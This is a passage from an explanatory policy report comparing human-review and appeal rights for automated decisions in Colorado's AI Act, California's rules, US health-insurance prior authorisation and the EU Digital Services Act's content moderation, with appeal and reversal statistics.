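The Act can apply even when a human makes the final decision. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that it has no general exception for companies whose staff review every output. Unlike an applicant who relies on Article 22, an applicant in Colorado can request a review if the software's output affected the result, even if an employee did real work on the decision.

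Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of an employer that uses software to rank several hundred applicants and mainly interviews those with the highest scores. The manager may judge the people he interviews fairly and independently, but he never meets the applicant the software ranked 310th.

The Act excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate or present information for human review. This exclusion is a weakness because a summary that leaves out an applicant's most relevant job can hurt her as much as a low score, but she has no right to a review under the Act.

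Because nobody can observe how a manager reached a decision, the October draft presumes material influence when three conditions are met. First, the software limited the options, set a threshold or produced something like a score or rank for the individual. Second, the decision-maker looked at that output, or someone used it to screen what the decision-maker saw. Third, the decision was consistent with the output.

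The company can rebut this by showing that the output was a trivial factor. It would help if the manager had the expertise and authority to reach his own decision and had independently analysed substantial primary evidence. It would count against the company if it had told staff in internal guidance to treat scores as authoritative, or if the software used data that no manager could reasonably check.

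The adopted rules seem to keep the core of this test. Barnes & Thornburg report that an output may count as material influence if the decision-maker reviewed it, if the company used it to filter or narrow the information he considered, or if it produced the decision without meaningful human involvement.

### The business objection

In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, asked the department to exempt decisions in which a human reviews the software's output and exercises independent judgment, even if the reviewer frequently agrees with the software. It wanted the test to be whether reviewers have the practical ability and authority to override the output, not whether they routinely do so. In September, it added in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that a correlation between outputs and decisions does not prove that the outputs caused the decisions.

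The second point is correct, since a manager may agree with the software simply because it is usually right.

The Chamber's position also suggests an argument that the Act gives employers a reason to stop having managers review files before a decision, if they owe everyone the same notices and reviews either way. An employer that rejects 1,000 applicants a year needs 250 hours if a manager spends 15 minutes on each file before deciding. If software rejects them alone and 40 people later request a review that takes an hour, the employer needs only 40 hours. Without the manager, applicants would lose the only person who might have noticed a mistake before it harmed them.

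Consumer groups, by contrast, wanted stronger rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in urging the department to strengthen them, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the October hearing.

The October draft itself contains a good reply to the incentive argument. A manager who really analyses the evidence can help the employer rebut the presumption, so careful work beforehand still has a legal benefit. He could, for example, record his own view of each applicant before he sees the score. He would also catch some mistakes, leaving fewer rejected people to notify.

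The Chamber's test would give employers a worse incentive, because an employer could avoid giving 1,000 people any right to a review by adding a manager who confirms every rejection in ten seconds. Almost any company can give an employee the authority to override a score, even if he lacks the time or inclination to use it. Uber's risk team in Krakow, for example, formally had the final say.

The incentive problem remains, though. If a manager reads the files carefully but also relies somewhat on the score, the employer pays for both his work and the later reviews. Some employers will probably decide that the reviews alone are enough.

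### Who falls outside, and who can enforce the Act

This Act would probably not help the courier with the misplaced map pin. It covers work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, and platforms usually treat couriers as independent contractors. It also excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology, and a fraud model flagged her account.

Most health-care providers and health insurers are exempt from the main provisions, except in their role as employers. Other insurers count as complying if they are subject to Colorado's separate law on insurers' algorithms. Coverage of financial services may have widened during the rulemaking. The August draft's definition did not mention loan servicing or debt collection, but PYMNTS reports that the adopted rules expressly include both.

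Public bodies are a larger gap. The Act lists essential government services and public benefits among the decisions it covers, but the department said in the cover letter to its October draft that the Act does not apply to state and local governments, and only encouraged them to comply voluntarily. Hiring a private contractor may not change this, because under the October draft whoever makes the decision bears the duties, even if another organisation runs the software. If a contractor's program wrongly recommends ending a family's food aid and the county does so, the family may have no right to review under this Act, though other laws give benefit recipients hearings.

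Only the attorney general can act under the Act against a company that ignores a request for review, because the Act gives individuals no new right to sue. Individuals keep their rights under other laws, such as those against discrimination. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, he must notify the company and give it 60 days to do so before he takes action. This requirement doesn't apply to knowing or repeated violations, and it expires on 1 January 2030. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

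The attorney general will have too few additional staff to check many refusals. For the fiscal year 2026–27, lawmakers gave his department $46,190 for the Act, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time post, or two days' work a week.

Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains that the department has said only that it will at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations". He argues that this statement is not binding and gives businesses nothing to plan with. The statement is not much use to applicants either, since a company that sincerely but wrongly believes a review would be unreasonable does not commit an egregious or intentional violation.

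From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases he has brought and how many companies he has allowed time to cure a violation. The Act doesn't require companies to publish how many people asked for a review or how many reviews changed the decision. Companies must keep records for three years to show that they complied, but without an investigation, outsiders can't calculate a contest rate or a reversal rate, let alone an error rate.

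### The xAI lawsuit

Enforcement might not begin on 1 January 2027. The AI company xAI challenged the 2024 law in federal court, and the US Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. On 27 April, the court issued an order, agreed to by the parties, that restricts enforcement of both the 2024 law and its replacement.

The order gives xAI 28 days after the final rules are adopted, until about 18 December 2026, to ask the court to block the Act. The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) explains that the attorney general may not start an investigation or take any other enforcement action over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. Moore & Van Allen note that xAI may decide not to make the request.

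The Act remains valid in the meantime, so companies must comply from 1 January. But if xAI files its request and the court rules on 1 March 2027, the attorney general could not pursue a landlord for ignoring an applicant's request for review in February. The applicant can't sue under the Act either.

### California's opt-out or appeal

California has taken a different approach in regulations under its general privacy law, which are separate from the state's bill on firing. Businesses must comply with the new rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027, the day Colorado's Act takes effect.

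A business that lets software make a significant decision, such as refusing a loan or a home, must normally let people opt out beforehand and have their case decided another way. According to Taft's *Reminder* (2026), it can instead provide a human appeal. The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

The opt-out works like a human-decision rule that applies only to people who ask for it. The regulations define automated decision-making as a process without human involvement, so the alternative has to involve a human. An appeal is a human-review rule. California therefore has both forms in one regulation but lets the business, rather than the person affected, choose between them.

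Most businesses will probably prefer appeals to opt-outs. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, and its software would refuse 3,000 of them. If 4 percent of all applicants opted out, employees would have to decide 400 cases, most of which the software would have approved. If 5 percent of the refused applicants appealed, employees would have to review 150 cases.

With appeals, reviewers also spend their time on people who have lost something, whereas someone who opts out doesn't yet know whether the software would have made a mistake. But an opt-out protects people before they lose anything, and they don't have to find out what went wrong. That makes it better for a renter who needs a flat this month, though a borrower who can wait a few weeks may lose little by having to appeal.

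California's rules are much easier to avoid than Colorado's, because they apply only if software replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. As under Article 22, the business first judges for itself whether its staff meet this test. An employer whose manager interviews only the applicants at the top of the list could fall under Colorado's Act, but in California it would argue that the manager made the decisions himself.

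The California rules also apply only to businesses that have revenue above about $28 million a year or handle a lot of personal data, for instance that of 100,000 people or households. Colorado's Act has no such thresholds, so a landlord with 12 flats is covered if he uses screening software.

On the other hand, California's list of decisions includes independent contracting, so a courier there might have a right to opt out or appeal if a large platform's software closed their account. A job applicant may have neither right. Zweifel-Keegan reports an exception for software that a business uses solely to assess how well a candidate would perform, provided that it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. If such a tool misread an applicant's test answers, she could ask for a human review in Colorado, but in California the employer could refuse.

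## Health insurance denials: both forms applied to the same decision

Colorado's Act exempts most health insurers, but patients in the United States often have both kinds of protection. If an insurer wants to refuse a treatment as unnecessary, the law often requires a clinician to make or check that decision, and the patient can then appeal. Some insurers must also report how many refusals they issue and reverse, which provides rare evidence of how the two protections work together.

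The usual setting is prior authorisation, where the insurer must agree to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. Suppose a surgeon wants a 78-year-old woman to spend three weeks in a nursing facility after a hip operation to relearn to walk safely. His office sends the insurer a request with her medical notes. Software compares the request with the coverage rules and may approve it within seconds. If something doesn't match, the software passes the file to a nurse or doctor, perhaps with a recommendation.

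Insurers use prior authorisation to avoid paying for useless or fraudulent care, which is a real problem. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* cites a warning from federal inspectors that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use on chronic wounds, had risen by nearly 700 percent in two years. But an insurer also saves money when it refuses care that a patient needs.

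The courier kept working while her file sat in a queue, but the hip patient gets no rehabilitation until somebody approves it. A rule that only a human may refuse the patient's request does not help her if the insurer never answers.

### What a clinician must decide in California

California enacted Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in September 2024. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 1120*, 2024), an insurer's software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that a patient does not need the care her doctor requested. That person must consider the doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where it applies, and her individual circumstances.

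The rule applies only to denials based on medical necessity. If the insurer refuses because the patient's cover has lapsed, no clinician has to look at the file.

California seems to require a clinician only where the patient could lose something, much as *AllotNet* does for households that need aid. Ordinary staff may approve a request, and the ban on software mentions only denying, delaying and modifying care. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to a clinician, but reading it to include approvals fits poorly with the rest of the law.

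The law also requires an insurer to decide within five business days of receiving the information it needs, or within 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to her health. The state can fine insurers that miss these deadlines, but a missed deadline does not count as approval. If care is already under way, the insurer can't stop it until it has notified the patient's doctor and the doctor has agreed to a new care plan. This rule resembles suspensive effect, but it applies before anyone appeals.

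When an insurer refuses a request, it must give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible. The hip patient's surgeon could call the clinician and explain that the patient lives alone on the third floor. Insurers must also look for trends in complaints, correct the problems they find and periodically revise their software, but they don't have to reopen earlier refusals that those problems may have caused.

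SB 1120 sets no minimum time for reading a file, and it doesn't forbid software from recommending a refusal. A physician who reads "criteria not met" and agrees after 30 seconds could claim to have considered everything the law lists. A refusal by a physician who never opened the file would be much harder to defend.

Other states have followed, and Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a growing body of such laws. Their wording differs in ways that affect patients:

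- Nebraska's 2025 law forbids insurers to use AI as the *sole* basis for refusing care as medically unnecessary, which leaves room for the same argument as GDPR Article 22.
- Texas, also in 2025, barred reviewers from letting an automated system make an adverse decision even in part. An insurer could still argue that a recommendation is not part of the decision.
- Arizona's rule, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from anyone or anything else.

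Arizona's wording comes closest to describing what the clinician must do. But federal law largely overrides state laws for Medicare Advantage and for employers that pay their staff's medical claims themselves. For Medicare Advantage, a federal rule requires a physician or other professional with suitable expertise to review a request before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary.

### Medicare's pilot with technology firms

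Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, used to require prior authorisation for only a few services. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) extended it in six states to 13 more services, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Six technology companies screen the requests in this six-year pilot, called WISeR.

CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* allows software to approve a request by itself, which CMS wants wherever possible, but requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. The company should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could seriously endanger the patient. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and discuss it with another physician.

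The formal right of appeal applies to denied *claims*, meaning bills that Medicare refuses to pay, so the doctor has to treat the patient before either of them can appeal. Before treating the patient, she must warn them in writing that Medicare may not cover the treatment. A patient who can't risk a bill for several thousand dollars can only hope that a new request succeeds.

CMS pays the companies a share of the money they save Medicare. It says it will penalise them for inappropriate denials, may expel those that are often wrong, and won't pay them for a denial that is later overturned on appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records and found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent.

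Suppose a company earns $1,000 by refusing a $5,000 procedure and nothing by approving it. Even with the largest reduction, it earns $900 for refusing, so a wrongful refusal pays more than an approval unless the patient has the procedure anyway and wins an appeal. According to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, CMS's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". A CMS official told KFF Health News before the launch that the companies could not be paid based on their denial rates. That may be technically true, but a company paid from savings still has a reason to refuse.

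Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. These numbers don't show how many refusals were wrong, since CMS chose services it suspected doctors were overusing.

Review by clinicians in Texas seems to have changed outcomes. About 62 percent of requests there were approved on first submission, and 84 percent after physicians at the company Cohere Health had reviewed them, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. If both figures cover the same requests, the physicians approved 22 of every 38 that were not approved at first. Some of those may only have needed a missing document, but if the physicians had simply confirmed the software's answer, all 38 would have remained unapproved.

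Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready. It planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. The rules allowed this because only refusals need a clinician, so the unfinished software would cost Medicare money without depriving patients of treatment.

It is less clear who makes the refusals. CMS describes a review by the company's clinician, but an unnamed engineer said in Think Global Health's *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* that CMS employees make the final decisions. The head of Oklahoma's company also suggested that CMS had authority over denials. A doctor who wants to argue with the person responsible needs to know where that person works, and California's requirement to provide a name and telephone number would solve this problem.

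Some of the pilot's effects don't involve a denial that anyone could review. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes a research letter in *JAMA* that compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country and found that use of the targeted services fell by about 20 percent in the first six months. The researchers could not tell how much of the lost care was wasteful. Some patients may have given up before anyone requested approval, and neither a clinician's review of requests nor an appeal can help them.

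### The appeal ladder in Medicare Advantage

A Medicare Advantage patient can appeal before treatment. There are five levels:

1. The insurer reconsiders its refusal. The reviewer must not have taken part in the original decision and must be a physician with suitable expertise if the dispute concerns medical necessity.
2. If the insurer still refuses any part of the request, it must send the case to an independent reviewer who works under contract to Medicare.
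3. An administrative law judge hears the case, if enough money is at stake.
4. The Medicare Appeals Council can review the judge's decision.
5. A federal court can hear cases above a higher threshold.

The patient or her doctor must start the first appeal, but the case then moves to the independent reviewer automatically. This is an advantage over a platform's appeal process, because a tired or confused patient doesn't have to object twice to reach someone outside the company.

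Few cases get that far. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, gives the latest yearly figures for requests and first-level appeals. The counts of appeals and reversals below are calculated from its percentages.

| Stage in 2024 | Number | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
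| Refused in full or in part | 4.1 million | 100% |
| Appealed to the insurer | about 472,000 | 11.5% |
| Reversed in full or in part | about 381,000 | 9.3% |

Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the refusals that were contested, but only 11.5 percent were contested. They therefore corrected about 9.3 percent of all refusals, or one in 11, on first appeal. The share eventually corrected is somewhat higher, because these figures omit later levels of appeal and new requests that succeeded.

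The other 3.7 million refusals were not necessarily wrong. People who appeal differ from those who don't, and KFF notes that a reversal may only mean that the first request lacked a document. If 13 percent of all refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, as in the federal inspectors' 2019 sample, about 533,000 refusals were wrong. At least 152,000 of those would have remained after the first level of appeal, even if every reversal had corrected a wrong refusal.

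Appeal outcomes vary widely. At Kaiser, which unusually for an insurer generally runs its own hospitals, patients and doctors appealed 1.6 percent of refusals and won 51 percent of those appeals, so less than 1 percent of all refusals were reversed on appeal. In traditional Medicare in 2022, before the pilot, the share was 1.8 percent. Centene, a large insurer, reversed 95.5 percent of appealed refusals.

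These insurers were already subject to the federal rule that a clinician must review a refusal on medical grounds. Centene's clinicians may have lacked documents that arrived with the appeals. If they had the same file both times, their first review was poor. KFF's figures don't show which explanation is right, because insurers don't report what changed between the refusal and the reversal.

Since 2026, insurers have had to publish the shares of requests they approve, refuse, and approve after appeal. A patient choosing a plan can see that an insurer often reverses its denials, but not whether it does so for hip patients or for people who need a wheelchair.

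### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In March 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that Cigna, another large insurer, had a system called PxDx that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Internal documents showed that the doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

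Cigna replied that it uses the technology to check the coding on standard, low-cost procedures and to pay physicians faster. This defence has some merit, because if a plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the claim lists a different one, a doctor may learn little from the rest of the file. But the doctor's signature then adds little to the decision. Cigna could let software reject such claims openly, without suggesting that a physician had considered the patient, and make it easy to correct a wrong code.

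These claims were for care that patients had already received. For prior authorisation requests, Cigna's internal dashboards in early 2022 listed a handling time of four minutes, according to reporting reposted by PNHP, a doctors' organisation. That is 200 times as long as a PxDx refusal, but Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, recalled colleagues telling her they couldn't do the cases well in that time.

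Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in California in July 2023. They allege that it uses PxDx to refuse claims for medically necessary care and breaks a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. The Hospitalist reported that Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable". In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed parts of the case and let others proceed, without deciding whether Cigna had wrongly refused anyone.

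Outside the lawsuit, the chair of a House committee wrote to Cigna that the high rate of successful appeals suggested patients were paying for care their plans should have covered. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) also reported that California's insurance department was working with other states to investigate.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns influence that is harder to observe. The company's subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict, which compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate how long she will need care after leaving hospital. For our hip patient, it might predict 14 days when her surgeon wants 21.

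The families of two deceased men sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that it used these predictions to stop paying for nursing care too early and disciplined employees who departed from them. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It says the tool helps staff, families and providers plan a patient's care, and that physicians decide coverage under Medicare's criteria.

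The complaint also alleges an error rate of 90 percent, but that figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. It further alleges that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. If both figures were right, appeals would correct fewer than two refusals in every thousand. KFF reports a far higher appeal rate for UnitedHealth and other insurers, although its figure covers all kinds of prior authorisation, not just nursing care.

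In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to proceed. He did not rule on whether the allegations about nH Predict are true, so they remain unproven.

The families rely on UnitedHealth's plan documents, under which clinical staff and physicians were to decide on coverage. The members suing Cigna similarly point to plans under which a medical director decides what is medically necessary. An insurer can therefore bind itself by contract to have humans decide, even where no statute requires it. A court interpreting such a promise will have to ask, as the judges in Amsterdam did about Uber, whether employees did more than confirm what the software proposed.

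If the allegation about discipline is true, a reviewer at naviHealth could see the patient's notes, disagree with the prediction and still have good reason to follow it, however much time they had with the file.

### When a reversal comes too late

A patient who wins an appeal against a PxDx refusal has already had the treatment and gets her money back, though she may have worried about the bill or borrowed to pay it. When an insurer refuses care in advance, the patient also loses time, and treatment approved later may not achieve as much as it would have without the delay.

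Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had seven days to answer a standard request, down from 14. They then have up to 30 days to decide an appeal about care the patient hasn't yet received. If the hip patient's insurer used all this time and she appealed on the day of the refusal, she would get her answer on day 37. Her rehabilitation was supposed to last 21 days. By day 37 she might have paid for it herself, and the insurer could refund her. If she had gone home instead, she might already have fallen or lost strength that she would not regain.

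In Medicare's pilot, too, a New Jersey doctor said that approval for one patient's back procedure came only after the patient had gone to hospital for more expensive care, according to Word & Brown's *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. By then the approval was of no use to the patient. One request in CMS's records waited 83 days for an answer, and a doctor's office in Ohio reported cancelling operations after waits of more than six weeks.

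Expedited appeal is meant to prevent this. In Medicare Advantage, a patient can ask for one if the normal wait could seriously harm her life, her health or her ability to regain maximum function. If a physician makes or supports the request, the insurer must expedite the appeal and answer within 72 hours. If it denies the care again, the independent reviewer also has 72 hours. The hip patient could then have a first decision, an appeal and an outside review in about nine days, if her request was urgent from the start and nobody lost time passing on the file.

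Nine days may be fast enough for her, especially if the hospital keeps her until then. But an expedited appeal doesn't require the insurer to cover her rehabilitation while she waits. It also depends on a doctor's office recognising the danger and sending the request immediately, so it is more useful to patients whose doctors have staff for this work.

A separate fast appeal applies when an insurer stops paying for nursing care that has already begun, as in the UnitedHealth case. The patient normally gets two days' notice and can go straight to an independent reviewer, who should decide within days. If she stays in the facility and loses the appeal, she may have to pay for the extra time herself. A family that can't afford this may take her home before the reviewer decides.

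The insurer may save money by being slow. If the hip patient gives up on rehabilitation on day 20 and wins her appeal on day 37, the insurer never pays for her rehabilitation, but the reversal still counts as a successful appeal in the yearly figures. A rule that treated a missed deadline as approval would make the insurer bear the cost of missing it, but would not help a patient whose insurer uses every day the law allows.

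## Content moderation in the EU: human review for a very large number of automated decisions

Online platforms in the EU make 4.1 million decisions about posts, product listings and accounts in under five hours. Medicare Advantage insurers refused that many requests for care in all of 2024, few enough that a clinician could in principle check each one. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, lets software make the platforms' decisions and gives people several ways to challenge them afterwards.

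Platforms must send a record of each decision to a public database. Around the start of September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion records from the previous 180 days, or about 245 a second. They came from 367 platforms, which labelled 43 percent of the decisions as fully automated.

Most of these records don't concern speech. Maynard's *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons* finds that a few marketplaces dominate the total, with Google Shopping alone delisting hundreds of millions of products a month. The eight largest social media platforms sent 630 million records in the second half of 2025, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026).

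The 43 percent figure is probably too low. Trujillo and colleagues note that Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their own reports, yet labelled no records as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its records as manual but supposedly handled the posts on the day they appeared, a combination the researchers consider implausible.

### Why no human decides first

Lawmakers could require a human decision before a post appears or before a platform removes it. Requiring one before a post appears would end social media in its present form. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter.

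Meta removed less than 1 percent of that content, so requiring a human decision before each removal would be less extreme. But half a percent of 200 billion would still be a billion removals a quarter. The delay would also do more harm than it did to the courier's platform, because posts would stay up while they awaited review. People can lose their savings to a fake investment advert within hours.

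The argument for a human decision before the act is stronger for accounts, since someone who loses one may lose years of photographs or a source of income. But the numbers are still very large, with accounts making up more than three-quarters of Meta's records, or over 175 million in six months. Many of these accounts were presumably fake. A narrower rule, which the DSA does not have, could require a human decision only for accounts that are several years old or that earn their owner money.

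### From the statement of reasons to court

A painter in Antwerp posts a picture of one of her nude paintings to announce a three-week exhibition. The platform allows painted nudes, but its classifier (software that sorts posts into categories) mistakes the painting for a photograph and removes the post.

Under Article 17, the platform must send the user a statement of reasons by the time the removal takes effect. The platform has to give the facts behind the decision and the rule the user allegedly broke, disclose whether it used software to find the post or to decide on it, and explain how to object.

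Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives a user whose post has been removed at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds to think the post was allowed, the platform must restore it "without undue delay", but the Act sets no deadline in days. The post stays offline while the user waits for a decision.

Platforms must have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, and may not make these decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". This rule does not guarantee meaningful review, since a platform could arguably comply by having an employee confirm a batch of answers drafted by software.

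Article 20 is broader than the other rights to review in that someone who reported a post can also challenge the platform's decision to leave it up. The courier and the hip patient could challenge only what a company had done to them.

Platforms' complaint systems may not meet the law's standard. The Commission has made a preliminary finding that Meta doesn't offer users a compliant way to challenge moderation decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. It objected partly because users apparently couldn't explain themselves or add evidence. In such a system, the painter couldn't tell the reviewer that the picture shows a canvas, and the reviewer might repeat the classifier's mistake. KPMG compared independent auditors' reports on the platforms and lists complaint handling among the duties that drew the most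 negative opinions.

Article 23 also requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that YouTube imposed 1.5 million of these suspensions in the second half of 2025. The rule protects reviewers' time, but it lets each platform judge which complaints against its own decisions are unfounded.

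If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the painter take the dispute to an out-of-court body that a national regulator has certified as independent. The body charges her nothing or a nominal fee and normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must engage with it in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision.

She can go to court at any stage, and a judgment would bind the platform, but judges may say little about the platform's own rules. In September 2025, a Berlin court referred repeatedly to the DSA in a ruling on LinkedIn's removal of posts about Covid-19, and some readers concluded that the Act had given LinkedIn legal cover. According to Brussels Signal's *EC denies Digital Services Act is behind LinkedIn censorship* (2025), the Commission answered that LinkedIn had applied its own terms and conditions and that the DSA doesn't require platforms to remove specific content.

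According to the European Commission, platforms made 99 percent of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms. A reviewer will therefore usually ask whether a post broke the platform's rules. If a platform banned painted nudes, a painter who complained about the removal of one would probably lose, even if the rule were a bad one.

### What the platforms' figures show

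According to the European Commission, users had appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms by February 2026, and the platforms had reversed 30 percent of them, or about 50 million. Many of those mistakes would have remained without a right to complain.

The largest platforms report every six months and have used a common template since February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The table below shows the number of complaints per moderation action in the second half of 2025. Maynard compiled the complaint counts, and Trujillo and colleagues collected the action counts from the same round of reports. The action counts include only actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms.

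| Service | Actions | Complaints | Contest rate | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 15.4 million | 6.0% | 46.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 227.7 million | 15.3 million | 6.7% | 35.7% |
| YouTube, including adverts | 78.2 million | 7.0 million | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.13 million | 0.7% | 11.8% |

On these figures, TikTok reversed about 2.8 percent of its actions after a complaint. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison argued that successful appeals set a minimum for the number of errors, so this rate can be used to check the accuracy TikTok reports for its software. TikTok gives its automated moderation a precision of 97.6 percent, which means that 2.4 percent of the posts the software flags as violations are not violations. That is lower than the minimum implied by the appeals. The two figures are compatible, however, if more than about 13 percent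 of the reversals concerned something other than automated flags, such as decisions by human moderators or posts that TikTok had at first left up.

That uncertainty affects every row. The complaint totals include complaints about posts that a platform left up, but the action totals exclude decisions to leave posts up, so the contest rates may be too high. Some complaints also concern actions from before July 2025.

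The platforms don't count actions in the same way either. Excluding adverts reduces YouTube's actions to 30 million and raises its contest rate from 9 to 23 percent, though some of the complaints may be about adverts. Snapchat reported 19.8 million actions but sent only 2.45 million records to the public database. Based on the database count, its contest rate would be 5.3 percent, eight times the rate based on its reported actions.

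For the same six months, TikTok reported 259 million actions and sent 169 million records to the database, while Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* gives 112 million removals. The removal figure is lower partly because removals are only one kind of action, but the first two totals should roughly agree.

The reversal rates are even harder to compare. YouTube reverses 9.6 percent of contested decisions and TikTok 46.2 percent. YouTube's rate may be lower because its software makes fewer mistakes, its reviewers defer to the software more, or its users send more hopeless complaints, as its 1.5 million suspensions suggest. The online shop SHEIN reverses 93.5 percent, but a reversed removal may still have been right at the time, for example if the seller won by supplying a missing safety certificate.

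Platforms must also report the median time they take to decide a complaint, but Maynard leaves this figure out of the compilation. For the painter, the median time matters more than the reversal rate because her exhibition lasts only three weeks.

The number of people available for this work is falling. Social Media Today reports that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, and that software made 94.1 percent of its 104 million removals without human review. It also reports that Meta's EU staff fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between its two 2026 reports. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators whose work doesn't depend on a particular language, but Trujillo and colleagues note that it gave no context for the number.

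These totals include people who moderate posts initially, so they don't show how many people handle complaints. TikTok received roughly 4,000 complaints per moderator in six months. The vague requirement of "supervision" becomes more important as headcount falls, though the fall doesn't necessarily mean that reviews are getting worse, since better software could leave fewer mistakes to contest.

### The out-of-court bodies

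Very few users go further than the platform's own complaint system. On Maynard's figures, the largest platforms left about 27.6 million contested decisions in place in the second half of 2025, and users took 14,989 disputes to an out-of-court body, about one for every 1,800 decisions left in place. Unlike a Medicare Advantage patient, whose failed appeal goes to the next stage automatically, the user has to find a suitable body and start again.

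Appeals Centre Europe, a body based in Dublin, takes disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, in which it made more than 10,200 decisions:

| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For the user, after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| For the platform, after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
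| For the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

When a platform doesn't send the content, the centre issues a default decision for the user without judging whether the platform was right. When the centre did see the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of cases. It disagreed more often about content that platforms had left up (63 percent) than about content they had removed (52 percent).

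Maynard calculates that 85.5 percent of out-of-court decisions went against the platforms and concludes that they "lose badly" at this stage. That total probably includes default decisions. If so, it mainly shows that platforms didn't send the files. With defaults included, the centre's own figure would be 88 percent.

Users who have lost an account benefit least from the process. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but decided fewer than 150 after seeing the content. It agreed with the platform in about two-thirds of those, so a user's win by default is weak evidence that the suspension was wrong.

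Disputes took 65 days on average to decide, by which time the painter's exhibition would have closed. A Czech photographer with a similar problem went to the centre in December 2025 after Meta removed an artistic nude from Facebook, and Meta restored the photograph in March 2026.

Nobody can say how often platforms comply with the centre's decisions, because platforms don't consistently report back to it. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on hate speech disputes brought by three civil society groups. About two-thirds went against the platform, but the centre knew of only a handful that platforms had implemented. In the other cases, platforms rejected the decision or didn't respond.

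Thomas Hughes, who leads the centre, said after its first report that the centre had sometimes succeeded "despite platforms, not because of them", as quoted in Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. By then YouTube had sent the centre no content, and the centre had decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube. YouTube and the centre have since agreed on how to share data.

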